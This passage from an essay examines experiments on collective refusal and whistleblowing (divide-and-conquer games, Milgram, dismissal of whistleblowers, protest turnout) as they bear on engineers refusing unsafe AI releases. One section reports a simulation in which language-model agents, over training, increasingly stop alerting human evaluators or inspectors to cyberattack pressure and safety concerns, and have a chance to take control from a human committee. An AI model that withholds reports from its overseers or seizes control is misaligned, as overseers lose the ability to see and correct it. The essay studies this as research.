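The model predicts that the beneficiary's message will determine the outcome, and the data fit this prediction well. The next table shows how many divide-and-conquer attempts ended in a successful joint challenge after each combination of messages, across all rounds.

| Who signalled resistance | Groups of one round | Eight rounds | Random length | Fifty rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
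| Neither | 0 of 141 (0%) | 0 of 105 (0%) | 0 of 73 (0%) | 0 of 142 (0%) |
| Only the victim | 5 of 443 (1%) | 9 of 246 (4%) | 7 of 263 (3%) | 4 of 155 (3%) |
| Only the beneficiary | 9 of 78 (12%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Both | 110 of 228 (48%) | 80 of 115 (70%) | 91 of 140 (65%) | 56 of 88 (64%) |

Victims and beneficiaries almost never resisted together when the beneficiary had not signalled resistance. Among strangers grouped for a single round, victims signalled resistance in 75 per cent of attempts and beneficiaries in 34 per cent, so a victim's signal carried little information. In these groups, a victim who was the only one to signal resistance was not significantly more likely to challenge than a victim in a pair where nobody had signalled. In groups that stayed together, a victim who signalled alone was significantly more likely to challenge than one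 in a pair where nobody had signalled, but the beneficiary seldom joined her.

The causal evidence comes from comparing students who could send messages with students who couldn't, and those differences are smaller than the ones in the table. The table's percentages don't show that the messages caused the resistance, because students who were going to challenge anyway would naturally say so, and the percentages would look much the same even if nobody had listened.

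The promises were often broken, but they were still reliable enough to act on. In 118 of the 228 cases where two strangers both signalled resistance, at least one of them didn't follow through. A victim earns 1 by challenging alone, 7 by challenging with the beneficiary and 2 by giving in. Victims who challenged after two promises were joined by the beneficiary at least 48 per cent of the time, so they earned at least 3.9 on average. An engineer can likewise find a colleague's promise useful without being sure of it, but if she stood to lose ten times as much from a failed refusal, a promise kept about half the time wouldn't be enough.

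In an office, the equivalent of the beneficiary is a colleague who would gain from the release, perhaps because she owns shares in the company or is in line to lead the product. By analogy, her saying "I intend to refuse" should do more to encourage joint refusal than the same words from an engineer who has been objecting for months, since everyone already knows the engineer's position. The analogy is loose because both colleagues might gain from the release.

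Messages also helped people avoid challenging alone. Exactly one responder challenged in 28 to 42 per cent of divide-and-conquer attempts without messages, depending on the treatment, and in 22 to 29 per cent with them. The model explains this too, because a victim who can't communicate has to decide without knowing what the beneficiary will do, whereas one who has just read "acquiesce" can save her unit. The reduction appears in the first round of a new group in all four arrangements, so it is better supported than the rise in joint resistance.

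This may be more valuable at work than in the game, since an employee who refuses alone could lose her job. A colleague who admits that she is going to sign helps the would-be refuser avoid that risk, but she may also prevent the only refusal that would have happened. If one refusal is enough to stop a deployment, or to make a senior manager look at the test results again, honest signals that colleagues will sign could lead to fewer useful refusals.

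Sharing the proceeds with one responder seems to have affected resistance more than messages did. Responders resisted together fairly readily when both had lost something. In the first ten rounds, across all the treatments in the 2012 paper, they defeated 69 per cent of leaders' attempts to take from both. No treatment average in the first table is close to that figure, although leaders chose whom to take from, so this isn't a controlled comparison. After the first ten rounds, 95.5 per cent of transgressions were divide-and-conquer, in which the leader took from one responder and shared the proceeds with the other.

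### Letting people write what they like

Employees can explain why they are worried, ask questions and plead with one another, rather than just signal X or Y. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, found that the joint resistance rate rose from 15 per cent with restricted messages to 58 per cent with free-form chat. This is the largest effect of communication that they have reported for the game as a whole, and the 15 per cent already includes the effect of simple signals.

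Unlike a single binary message, chat lets people choose their words and go back and forth several times. Cason and Mui found that the choice of words accounted for more of the gain. This seems plausible, because a victim who can write sentences can try to change a beneficiary's mind, whereas a single choice of X or Y only lets the beneficiary reveal what she already intended. The transcripts suggest that victims did try, since they started writing sooner and wrote more vigorously than beneficiaries, who more often proposed that both acquiesce.

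Wang and Houser suggest another advantage of ordinary language, which earlier studies found coordinates people better than bare signals of intention. They propose that readers also respond to attitude, meaning how strongly the sender wants the other person to follow her message. "I suppose I'll refuse" and "I am refusing, please do it with me" announce the same action, but the second shows a stronger wish for a colleague to join, so the colleague has good reason to treat them differently.

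Conversation also gives people a chance to reach an agreement. He, Offerman and van de Ven model coordination between people whose interests partly conflict, and assume that players ignore what was said unless they have agreed on something that leaves neither worse off. A standard beneficiary loses 2 by joining a successful challenge, so she cannot make such an agreement. A joint resistance rate of 58 per cent would then require that many of the student beneficiaries cared about something besides their own payoff, or came to while chatting.

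Divide-and-conquer also stops being profitable at 58 per cent. With the payoffs of the earlier experiments, a leader who took from one responder and paid the other would average about 3.4, compared with 6 for leaving both alone. With simple signals, the leader was usually better off taking, although the signals discouraged some leaders from trying.

Teams make many of the decisions at a company. When groups made every decision in the game, Cason and Mui found that adding communication also helped to deter leaders, even though the same groups met repeatedly. Groups often behave more selfishly than individuals in other experiments, so a safety team might have been easier to buy off than a single engineer. Leaders transgressed at the same rate in the group game as in the individual one.

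### How far this carries over to AI companies

An experiment with two responders, both of whom must refuse for the refusal to succeed, can't show whether an engineer in a larger team would be tempted to free-ride on hearing that colleagues intend to refuse. There seem to be no larger versions with messages. The research index IDEAS lists about twenty works that cite Cason and Mui's 2007 experiment, the latest from 2025, and no title mentions a replication or a version with more responders. The list is incomplete, since it omits Rigdon and Smith.

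The stakes were small. Students at Purdue typically earned between $25 and $40 per session, and at that scale each challenge cost roughly ten cents. Many people would spend ten cents to retaliate against someone who had just taken their money, but far fewer would risk a salary. Joint refusal is therefore likely to be less common at a company than in the laboratory, unless people's motives are also stronger. It is less clear how higher stakes would change the effect of signals, because an engineer with a lot to lose has more reason to find out what her colleagues will do but also more reason to doubt them.

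The neutral wording has a similarly uncertain effect. It labels the choices X and Y, which keeps the students' attention on the payoffs and helps the experimenter test a theory about payoffs. Someone who believes that a system could kill people may be much more willing to act than a student whose partner has lost a few dollars. But a manager's authority, which Person 1 did not have, would make her less willing.

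Students may not resemble AI researchers in their willingness to defy a leader either, but experimenters can run such games with other people. *Collective Resistance Under Authoritarianism* randomly assigned villagers in China to the role of elites or masses, and the masses could win a larger share of the resources only by protesting unanimously. An experiment that let some villagers exchange messages and kept others silent would show whether the effect of signals depends on using students.

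Practice could also matter, because the students faced the same decision about 50 times, whereas an engineer may face one override order in her career. Among strangers with messages, both victims and beneficiaries were more likely to challenge early in the session than late, even after controlling for the content of the messages. Most of the rates above exclude the first 20 rounds, when people had had less time to learn that challenges tend to fail, so they may understate how readily people would resist the first time.

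Everybody in the laboratory also knew exactly what the leader had done and to whom. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) presents a theory in which divide-and-conquer works because bystanders can't tell whether an attack is a quarrel with one person or the start of a campaign against all of them. Those who think it is a quarrel stay out, and the isolated victim gives up. Staff at an AI company could face the same uncertainty after a first override order, which might be an exception for one release or a new policy. A well-informed colleague could then help by signalling what the order means. The collective resistance game leaves this out because its players have nothing to interpret.

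The direction of the effect probably carries over to the workplace better than its size does, since the 58 per cent figure comes from students playing for small sums of money. Engineers who share a worry and can talk about it privately should be more likely to refuse together than engineers who can't, and a conversation should help more than a show of hands.

Signals probably looked more effective in the experiments than they would be in an office, because every responder had to send one. A student who intended to acquiesce had to either admit it or lie, whereas an engineer can say nothing. Her colleagues then have to guess whether she is undecided, afraid that a manager will see the message, or content with the release, and she may be least willing to tell the colleagues who most need to know.

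## How leaders in experiments treat those who resist

In one treatment of their 2007 experiment with the collective resistance game, Cason and Mui let the leader read the responders' messages. Responders wrote differently, and leaders used the messages to choose whom to take from.

The payoffs give both sides a reason to behave like this. Suppose the responders announce their intentions before the leader moves, and he believes them. If both announce "challenge", he leaves them alone and each gets 8. If A announces "challenge" and B announces "acquiesce", he takes from A and pays B, since he needs only one responder to acquiesce. A gets 2 and B gets 9. If both announce "acquiesce", he takes from both and each gets 2. So if A expects B to announce "challenge", she earns one unit more by announcing "acquiesce", and if she expects B to announce "acquiesce", announcing "challenge" gains her nothing.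 Announcing "challenge" could reassure the other responder in private, but if the leader hears it too, he may take from the person who said it.

Leaders who picked victims this way did not necessarily wish anyone harm. The software formed new groups in every round, and a leader who cared only about money would have used the messages too. When groups stay together, a leader can also consider each responder's past actions.

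### Punishing the beneficiary who challenges

Weingast expected repetition to help the responders, because each could threaten to abandon a partner who gave in even once. Responders who use these trigger strategies punish only people who acquiesce. The strategies work if the discount factor, meaning the present value of one unit received in the next round, is above 1/4. In the sessions where a die decided how long groups lasted, each group had a 7/8 chance of playing another round, which should have much the same effect as a discount factor of 7/8. Responders could therefore have used Weingast's strategies to deter every transgression from the first round onward. Without messages, leaders in those sessions still took from somebody in 87.9 per cent of the later rounds.

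Cason and Mui pointed out that leaders can remember the past too. In round 1, the leader takes from A and pays B. If B acquiesces, the leader does the same in every later round. If B challenges, the leader takes from B in round 2 and pays A. If A accepts the payment, the leader keeps taking from B for the rest of the game. He leaves both alone only if A challenges as well.

This can deter a beneficiary who sincerely wants the leader stopped. B in the earlier example, for instance, subtracts half a unit for every unit a transgressing leader gets. The table shows what each course is worth to B if the group lasts eight rounds and anyone who becomes a victim challenges once before giving up.

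| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Each of rounds 3 to 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B acquiesces throughout | 5 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| B challenges, and A challenges in round 2 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 62 |
| B challenges, and A takes the payment in round 2 | 7 | −3 | −2 | −8 |

B should challenge only if she thinks A is more than 69 per cent likely to support her in round 2. In a single-round game, a one-third chance of A's support would be enough. A is a victim in round 1 and will certainly join her then, but B hesitates because A might take the leader's money as soon as he offers it.

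Private messages don't solve this problem in the model. Every victim announces "challenge" in round 1, whatever she would do as a beneficiary, so B can't learn from A's message whether A would support B later. In round 2, a message from A can keep B from challenging alone, but this is worth only one unit and barely changes the 69 per cent.

The leader's threat is also credible, because it pays him to carry it out. After a joint challenge in round 1, he has seven rounds left and can earn 42 by leaving everyone alone. If he switches to B, he earns 56 if A takes the payment and 36 if A challenges and he then gives up. He can expect to earn more by switching unless he thinks A is more than 70 per cent likely to challenge.

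An engineer is in B's position if her manager has promised to let her lead a product in return for approving its release. If she refuses, the manager can offer the role to the colleague who objected first. She may know that this colleague thinks the product is unsafe but not whether he would turn down the role.

### What leaders did after a challenge

The experiment on repetition involved 378 students in 42 sessions. After every round, each student saw what everyone in the group had chosen. In all but six sessions, the responders kept the same labels for as long as the group lasted, so the leader knew which of them had challenged him.

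Cason and Mui looked first at eight-round groups in which the leader took from somebody in at least six rounds. In nine of these groups, the leader tried divide-and-conquer in round 1 and only the beneficiary challenged. Eight of those nine leaders then switched to targeting the beneficiary. In another 13 groups, both responders challenged in round 1. Ten of those leaders then switched to targeting the former beneficiary, even though their first transgression had failed and gained them nothing.

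Taken alone, these counts exaggerate the danger to a beneficiary, because they leave out the groups whose leaders soon stopped taking. Cason and Mui counted those groups separately. In 30 eight-round groups, the leader tried divide-and-conquer at some point but left everyone alone in at least half the rounds, including the last. The beneficiary had challenged in 26 of them. This count understates the danger, because it leaves out the leaders who didn't stop.

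A regression covering all the repeated games avoids both problems by comparing each leader's decisions with his own decisions at other times. If the beneficiary had challenged his last attempt at divide-and-conquer, the odds that he would switch to taking from her were about 2.3 times as high, and the odds that he would stop taking altogether were about 2.2 times as high. A challenge by the victim had no detectable effect on either.

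Her partner's next move matters a great deal, and here repetition does help. In the sessions with fixed labels and no messages, the victim of an attempt was much readier to challenge it if the previous attempt had met a joint challenge. The odds were 6 to 14 times as high as after an attempt that nobody had challenged. Seeing each other resist gives two responders better evidence of what the other will do than a promise would, but they can get that evidence only by exposing themselves to the leader.

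The two effects partly cancel out. Without messages, leaders transgressed significantly less often in the 50-round groups than among strangers. The drop was only marginally significant in the eight-round groups, and there was no significant change in the groups of random length. Leaders transgressed about as often among strangers who could send messages as in 50-round groups that couldn't, and the small difference could easily be chance.

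Resistance was more common early in a group's life. In groups of random length with messages, responders jointly defeated 33.0 per cent of divide-and-conquer attempts in the first three rounds and 16.3 per cent after that. In eight-round groups with messages, the figures were 26.4 and 11.3 per cent. Among strangers with messages, the rate was 12.6 per cent, so knowing that they would meet again made responders more likely to resist together at first but had little effect later.

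The decline may have causes other than leaders' targeting. *Cooperating to Resist Coercion* reports that successful resistance also fell over time in a different game, in which each person was tempted to let the others resist. In the collective resistance game, part of the decline arises because successful groups drop out of the count. Joint resistance also fell in six sessions in which the leader could not tell who had challenged him.

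### Hiding who challenged

Cason and Mui designed those six sessions to find out how much fear of the leader holds beneficiaries back. As in the ordinary version, the same three people stayed together for eight rounds and could not send messages. But before every round, the software reshuffled the labels "Person 2" and "Person 3" between the two responders. The leader could see that Person 3 had challenged as a beneficiary, but didn't know whether that student would be Person 2 or Person 3 in the next round. The responders could still keep track of each other, since there were only two of them.

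From round 21 onwards, beneficiaries challenged 30.2 per cent of divide-and-conquer attempts when the labels moved, compared with 12.8 per cent when they stayed fixed. Joint resistance was also higher with moving labels, at 24.8 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent. Both differences are statistically significant, although there were only six sessions of each kind. Joint resistance with moving labels also exceeded the 16.0 per cent in eight-round groups with fixed labels and messages. This last comparison was not planned, but it suggests that hiding resisters from the leader can increase joint resistance at least as much as letting them communicate.

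Cason and Mui attribute the increase to the leader's loss of power to target particular people. That is probably part of the reason, but reshuffling the labels also removed the reward for loyalty. With fixed labels, a beneficiary who never challenges can expect 9 in every round. With moving labels, she has an even chance of being the next victim, so she can expect an average of 5.5 if the leader keeps taking and 8 if he stops. Even a beneficiary who cares only about money then has a reason to want him stopped. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the increase.

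An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the labels fixed and telling the leader only whether his transgression had succeeded. A loyal beneficiary would keep her place, and the leader would not detect a lone challenger. With two responders, however, a joint challenge would still reveal both, because it succeeds only if both take part. Larger teams can better conceal who refused. If any three refusals from a team of five will stop a launch, and the manager learns only that it has stopped, he can't tell who refused.

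Most managers know more about who resisted than the leader in these sessions did. If an engineer declines to sign a release form, her signature is missing, and in a small team everybody can guess who wrote the objection. The leader in these sessions also had no way to investigate. A manager who wanted to know could question people one at a time, and those who had signed would have good reason to tell him.

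### Retaliation or a search for a weaker opponent

A leader who switches from A to B may be angry that B took his money and then challenged him. Or he may have worked out that B cannot be bought but A might be. Both explanations predict the same choice, so we can't infer his motive from the switch alone.

Some details favour calculation over anger as the explanation. When only the beneficiary challenged, the leader still got his full 8 and had no loss to avenge, yet eight of nine leaders switched. After a joint challenge, which left the leader with nothing, ten of 13 did. If anger over lost money were the main cause, a larger share should have switched after joint challenges. A victim who acquiesced while the beneficiary resisted also looks like an excellent person to pay next time. But this evidence is weak, because there were only 22 groups and some leaders were no doubt annoyed by disloyalty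 that cost them nothing.

The experimenter could run a cleaner test by replacing the leader after round 1 and showing the new leader what each responder did. The new leader would have the same strategic reason to take from B, but B would never have defied him. If the original leaders switch more often than the new ones, the difference is retaliation. The experimenter could also tell the leader that a computer will choose for both responders in the next round, with the same chance of challenging for each. B's past challenge would then not help predict the next round, so a leader who still preferred to take from her would be punishing her.

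B is worse off whatever the leader's motive. Her payoff falls from 9 a round to 2, and it would have stayed at 9 if she had acquiesced. But the motive affects what would protect her. A calculating leader leaves B alone once he believes that A is equally stubborn, whereas a vengeful one may harm her even when he loses by it. An experiment can show how common vengeful leaders are if harming a dissenter costs the leader money and brings him no later advantage.

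### Employers who can dismiss a whistleblower

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) reports an experiment with 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. Each group of four had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions. The employer could break a rule to gain 50 points. The third party then lost 70 points, or 50 if the prosecutor found out. The employee could report the employer to the prosecutor, who decided whether to investigate. If the prosecutor caught the employer, the employer paid a fine of 60 points. Finally, the employer could replace the employee with a computerised one, and the dismissed employee lost a wage of 40 points.

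The groups changed at random in each of the 30 rounds, so an employer had no reason to punish a particular employee to influence that person's later behavior. Mechtenberg and colleagues also varied how productive the employee and the replacement were, which changed how much a dismissal cost the employer. The table shows how often employers dismissed employees when the rules did not protect whistleblowers.

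| Effect of dismissal on the employer's payoff | Dismissals after a report | Dismissals after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 40 points | 99% | 97% |
| No change | 77% | 18% |
| Loses 10 points | 30% | 1% |
| Loses 50 points | 29% | 1% |

When dismissal was free, reporting raised an employee's risk of being dismissed by 59 percentage points. When employers had to pay to dismiss the whistleblower, most kept her, but about three in ten paid. They could expect nothing in return, so the search for a weaker opponent can't explain these dismissals.

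The last two rows are the most surprising, because the dismissal rate hardly changed even though an employer who dismissed a productive whistleblower lost five times as much in one version as in the other. Perhaps a minority of employers will punish a whistleblower even when they lose much more by doing so, within reason. But two groups of students are weak evidence for this, particularly as 50 points were worth about €3.30 and counted only if that round was one of the three that the experimenters drew for payment. Those stakes are small compared with the months of work a company could lose by dismissing a senior AI researcher.

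Some of the dismissed employees had also made false accusations. In the version where dismissing a productive employee cost 10 points, 29 per cent of all reports concerned an employer who had followed the rule. An employer who dismissed someone for an unfounded report may have been reacting to the injustice rather than to dissent itself. A manager who believes that an engineer's safety objection is mistaken might feel similarly.

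The threat of dismissal discouraged honest reports. Less productive employees who were almost certain to lose their jobs anyway reported 76 per cent of actual violations. When the replacement was no more productive than they were, so that they usually kept their jobs if they stayed silent, they reported only 48 per cent. Mechtenberg and colleagues also ran versions in which anyone who filed a report could not be dismissed. Employees then reported between 89 and 97 per cent of violations, depending on their productivity and the replacement's.

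But protection didn't improve detection in the main version of the experiment. Without protection, 29 per cent of violations went undetected, compared with 38 per cent with it. Prosecutors investigated 93 per cent of reports when employees had no protection and 65 per cent when they had it. Prosecutors had some reason to be sceptical of reports from protected employees, because protection gave those whose jobs were at risk a reason to report employers who had done nothing wrong, and the less productive ones did so 81 per cent of the time.

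Unfounded reports were only part of the problem. In another version, employees gained protection only if an investigation confirmed the violation. Less productive employees then made unfounded reports 19 per cent of the time and productive ones 5 per cent, so reports were more reliable than they had been without protection. Prosecutors still investigated only 79 per cent of reports. If managers react the same way, a promise never to dismiss anyone for refusing on safety grounds could lead them to take refusals less seriously, even when nearly all refusers are sincere.

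Reporting an employer differs from refusing his order in how much support an employee may need from colleagues. In the experiment, one report was enough to start an investigation, and the prosecutor handled everything after that, so the employee didn't need colleagues to join her. An engineer who refuses to approve a release may need two or three colleagues to refuse as well, and a manager who dismisses her could be trying to frighten them. The experiment excludes this motive because each employer had only one employee, so there were no others to see her dismissed.

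## Experiments on refusing orders that harm other people

Social psychologists have studied orders to harm other people since the early 1960s. An order to override a safety objection mainly endangers people outside the company, whereas responders in the collective resistance game mostly defend their own money. Employees in the whistleblowing experiment could report harm done to a third party, but nobody ordered them to cause it.

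### Milgram's disobedient peers

In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, Milgram (1965) first set up a situation in which many people would follow an order against their own judgement. Two men arrived at a Yale laboratory for a supposed memory study. One was a confederate, an actor working for the experimenter, and a rigged draw always made him the "learner". The experimenter strapped him into an electric chair in the next room. The participant tested him on word pairs and punished each mistake with a shock, going up one step each time on a scale from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the learner protested more and more insistently, and the experimenter told the participant to continue. Of 40 men, 26 went up to 450 volts and 14 refused at some point.

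Milgram then repeated the procedure with 40 new men and two more confederates, who posed as fellow teachers. One read out the word pairs, the other said whether the answers were right, and the real participant gave the shocks. After the 150-volt shock, when the learner first protested vehemently, the first confederate told the experimenter that he wouldn't go on and moved to another seat in the room. The experimenter failed to get him back and gave his task to the participant. After 210 volts the second confederate left too, saying "I'll have no part of it". The experimenter then ordered the participant to finish alone.

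This time 36 of the 40 refused. Milgram ran about twenty variations of the experiment, and this one undermined the experimenter's authority the most. In another version, the two confederates obeyed throughout. The table shows where the participants stopped in all three versions.

| Highest shock given | Working alone | Two peers refuse | Two peers obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 volts or less | 1 | 1 | 2 |
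| 150 volts (first peer refuses) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 165 to 195 volts | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 210 volts (second peer refuses) | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 225 to 435 volts | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| 450 volts (full obedience) | 26 | 4 | 29 |

The second refusal seems to have mattered more than the first. Before the second confederate left, 13 participants had stopped, compared with 8 at the same point among the men working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Then 12 of the remaining 27 stopped when he did. The learner's protests are unlikely to explain this, since nobody working alone stopped between 195 and 255 volts. In Granovetter's terms, some of these men may have had a threshold of two. But the first refusal might also have had a delayed effect, and Milgram didn't run a version in which only one confederate refused.

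The men in the baseline worked alone, so working in a team could account for some of the difference. That is unlikely, because the men in the version with obedient peers also worked in teams of three, and only 11 of 40 refused. But this comparison isn't neutral either, because the confederates told anyone who tried to leave that he couldn't quit.

Obedient peers added little to the experimenter's pressure. The number of men who obeyed fully rose from 26 of 40 to 29 of 40, a difference well within chance. Milgram suggested that the people obedient peers could have swayed were already obeying the experimenter. The groups were too small to detect a modest effect, but if he was right, a colleague who refuses reduces obedience more than a colleague who signs a release form increases it.

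### What a stated intention could and couldn't do

Milgram's participants saw others refuse but did not hear in advance that anyone meant to, so the jump from 14 to 36 doesn't show what a non-binding signal would have achieved. Milgram listed eight ways in which the refusals might have worked, and a private "I intend to stop" could plausibly work in some of them. It could give a participant the idea of stopping, suggest that stopping is a normal reaction, and confirm his suspicion that the shocks are wrong. It could not show him that people who refuse come to no harm, or that the experimenter cannot bring them back. It also would not leave two men in the room disapproving of every further shock while he alone bore responsibility for it.

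An experiment could test whether hearing a confederate say he will stop affects participants even if they never see him stop. At 135 volts, while the experimenter was out of the room, the confederate could say that he was going to stop soon. The experimenter could then call him away before he did. If more participants refused than when the confederate left without saying anything, the statement alone would have had an effect.

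Milgram's results offer a hint about how far to trust people who say they would refuse an order. He described the experiment to 40 other adults and asked them to predict what they would do. All 40 expected to defy the experimenter, and nobody expected to go beyond 300 volts. Of the men who faced the order alone, 26 went to 450 volts. The forecasts were hypothetical, and people might take more care over a promise that a colleague was going to rely on. Still, an engineer may sincerely say she would refuse to sign off on an unsafe release and later sign off on it.

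People also misjudged their own reasons afterwards. Of the 36 who refused, 27 said they would have stopped without the confederates' example, and only four called it the critical factor. Judging by the baseline, though, only about 14 would have stopped on their own. An inquiry that asked staff why they had refused would therefore probably understate how much they had influenced one another.

People reacted differently when others refused. One man who continued to the end said he had wanted to react as the other two did, but worried about how long the research would take if he left as well. Another decided that the two who left were being ridiculous. Engineers loyal to a project could feel the same way when colleagues drop out, particularly if they think the objection is exaggerated.

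Refusing was easier in Milgram's experiment than it would be at a company, for two reasons. First, refusal went unpunished. Milgram paid each man $4.50 on arrival and told him that nothing he did would affect the payment, and each participant saw the confederates refuse without being punished. If a manager dismissed the first engineer who refused, her colleagues would learn that they could lose their jobs too. Second, the participant controlled the switch, and nobody was left to take it over once both confederates had gone, so he could stop the shocks without knowing whether others would join him. The experiment shows that seeing others refuse can change what a person is prepared to do, but it did not test the coordination problem that Cason and Mui's responders had to solve.

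### Groups asked to help an oil company

*Encounters with Unjust Authority* (1982), by William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina, describes an experiment in which groups had to decide together how to respond to a dishonest request. Newspaper advertisements invited people to a paid discussion of community standards of behaviour. According to Daisy (2012), in *Gamson's study of disobedience*, a student's revision notes, the participants met in groups of nine and discussed a fictitious oil company that had fired an employee. *Explanation of independent behaviour* (2011), also student notes, reports that a consultant told each group that the employee, a petrol station manager, led an offensive lifestyle. The manager said the company had sacked him for speaking publicly about high petrol prices. The consultant wanted the participants to argue the company's side on film, for use in court.

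This resembles a deployment dispute more closely than giving electric shocks does. The participants supplied words and signatures that an organisation would use against someone who wasn't in the room, and they could discuss the request with others who had received it.

*Explanation of independent behaviour* reports that 32 of the 33 groups rebelled in some way and 25 refused to sign a consent form. At least seven groups therefore objected without refusing, as Boisjoly did at Thiokol. These figures are second-hand, from notes written for an exam. Because they count groups, they do not show how many of the roughly 300 participants would have refused, or whether all nine members refused in each of the 25 groups.

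Discussion may have contributed to the high rate of refusal. People who might have signed alone could hear somebody else call the request dishonest, and one early objection could have set off others. But every group held discussions, so there was no comparison group to test this. Perhaps most of the participants would have refused anyway, because the consultant was asking for something plainly unfair and had no power over them. He couldn't withhold a promotion, and they didn't have to see him at work the next day.

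Comparing groups that happened to dissent early with groups that did not would not show whether early dissent leads to refusal, because a group with several outspoken members would probably both object early and refuse in the end. To measure the effect of the objection itself, an experimenter would have to plant one in randomly chosen groups.

### Objections to both studies, and a later test

Both studies depended on deception. Milgram's participants believed that they were hurting a man, and one told an interviewer that he thought the learner was having a heart attack. Milgram revealed the truth afterwards and arranged a friendly meeting with the learner, but that can't undo the distress or the discovery that one would obey such an order. Gamson's participants had signed up for a discussion and were asked to help a company against a man it had dismissed. People can't give informed consent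 to a test of conscience unless they know that it is one, but if the experimenter explains everything beforehand, they will probably behave more as Milgram's 40 forecasters predicted.

Augustine Brannigan, in a book on social psychology's most famous experiments, including Milgram's, raises questions about their validity and replication and wants researchers to stop deceiving people. Some of Milgram's participants may have guessed that the shocks were fake, which would cast doubt on how many people obey a cruel order. It would cast less doubt on the difference between his versions of the experiment if about as many participants guessed in each, but three actors may have been harder to believe than one. The results also may not apply more widely, because all the participants were men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, and the same two refusals came at the same two points every time.

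Later experimenters have used milder orders. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), participants were told to make increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he failed a trial. Thirty per cent obeyed throughout, and the rest refused at some point. Insults are easier to give than 450-volt shocks, but participants may also have found it easier to walk away from such a trivial task. It is therefore hard to tell from a comparison with Milgram's 65 per cent whether people have become less obedient.

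Bocchiaro and Zimbardo also ran an experiment on peers, with 600 university students in six conditions. The experimenter asked students to write a persuasive message recruiting others from their college for a separate study that, by his description, would clearly put participants at risk. Students were more likely to disobey when other rebels were physically near them, when there had been earlier opposition to injustice, and when the experimenter made two demanding requests instead of one. The design differs too much from Milgram's to count as a replication, but the results are similar, with a larger sample and a more ordinary kind of wrongdoing. Both experiments concern people who can see that others are rebelling. An engineer who works remotely, or whose colleagues quietly leave their forms unsigned, might never see this.

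### AI agents asked to sign a false safety report

A 2026 simulation is closer in subject matter to an override order than any of these experiments, but its engineers are AI agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues trained a language model to work as a small organisation. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists. The copies share files and a message board. During training, they all receive the same reward for the organisation's total result, whatever each contributed.

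Zarov and colleagues tested how this training affected behavior in other situations by saving the model at ten points between steps 50 and 200 and running each saved version, or checkpoint, through several scenarios. In one, agents play engineers asked to sign a doctored safety report. An agent that refuses can also report the matter to a regulator. In a message board post, one agent mentions a known fire risk in a household product and a bonus it would lose by refusing. They ran each checkpoint through this scenario 30 times.

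At every checkpoint, at least 99 per cent of the engineers refused to sign. The share who also told the regulator varied much more. It was 68 per cent at step 50, fell to between 36 and 38 per cent at steps 165 to 170, returned to 68 per cent at step 190 and ended at 53 per cent. The difference between the first and last checkpoints is not statistically significant, so training did not clearly change reporting overall, but the dip and recovery are too large to be chance.

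Reporting fell further in two other scenarios. In one, agents could take control away from a human committee, but none did. At step 50, at least one concern reached an independent inspector in every run, but from step 100 onwards agents contacted the inspector or petitioned the committee in at most 7 per cent of runs. In the other, confederate agents pressed the rest to join a cyberattack. The others resisted, but the share of runs in which any of them alerted the human evaluators fell from 77 per cent to zero. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. They did not test this by training a second model that was rewarded for reporting.

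The safety-report scenario is almost no help in judging whether messages help agents refuse together. With 99 per cent refusing, a message could hardly raise the figure, and there was no version without a message board for comparison. Other scenarios in the paper are more informative. In a stag hunt that needed six of the eight agents, the share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training, as agents increasingly played safe. In another scenario, a crew was running out of air and two members had to leave to save the rest. The crew could draw lots, but nothing enforced the result. In two of the 30 runs at the last checkpoint, most of those drawn stayed and the air ran out. One of them had posted that it was "happy to go if the group thinks I should". The model's cooperation in these scenarios evidently depended on trusting other agents, unlike its readiness to refuse a dishonest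 order.

These results are not evidence of how human engineers behave. The agents at each checkpoint share the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so eight refusals are more like one person answering eight times than eight people deciding separately. The refusals also don't show that any agent refused because the others did. The forfeited bonus is only text, and the agents have no living expenses or careers to protect. The reporting rate also rose from under 40 per cent to 68 per cent in about twenty steps of training, with the scenario unchanged, and a company's staff don't go through anything comparable.

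The results are relevant to a company that might give such agents the work of engineers who refuse, but they come from a single training run of one model well behind the most capable. Language models also learn from human writing, in which conscientious engineers generally know what they ought to do, as did the 40 adults who told Milgram that they would stop.

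## Field experiments on learning what others intend

Experiments on protest marches test whether people become more willing to act when they learn that others intend to. They are a harder test than Cason and Mui's experiments because protesters can risk arrest or injury, while students who challenged the leader risked about ten cents a round.

To test whether people's expectations about turnout affect their own decision to march, researchers can correct those expectations for some people and not others. They ask each person whether she plans to take part and how many others she thinks plan to. Then they tell a randomly chosen group the true figure, and after the event they ask everyone whether they went. Because the group was chosen at random, a difference in turnout that is too large to be luck must come from hearing the figure. Observing who marches would not be enough, because people with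 politically active friends tend to expect a large turnout and also tend to march, and this would be so even if expectations had no effect.

Researchers record people's guesses about what others intend before telling them the actual figure, then analyse those who guessed too low separately from those who guessed too high. Suppose that 30 per cent of a company's engineers would refuse an order. An engineer who had guessed 10 per cent learns that she has more support than she thought, and one who had guessed 60 per cent learns that she has less. If the news encourages the first and discourages the second, the average effect could be zero even though both changed their minds.

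### Learning that more people plan to march

In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues used this method before a march in Hong Kong on 1 July 2016. Democrats marched every year on that date, the anniversary of the city's return to Chinese rule. The marches were legal and usually peaceful, but police had used batons and tear gas against earlier protests.

A week before the march, 17 per cent of the university students in the survey said they would go or probably would. The average guess of other students' plans was close, at 15.8 per cent, but individual guesses varied widely. On the day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure. Compared with students who didn't hear it, those who had guessed too low raised their estimate of how many fellow students would actually march by about 4.5 percentage points, and those who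 had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5.

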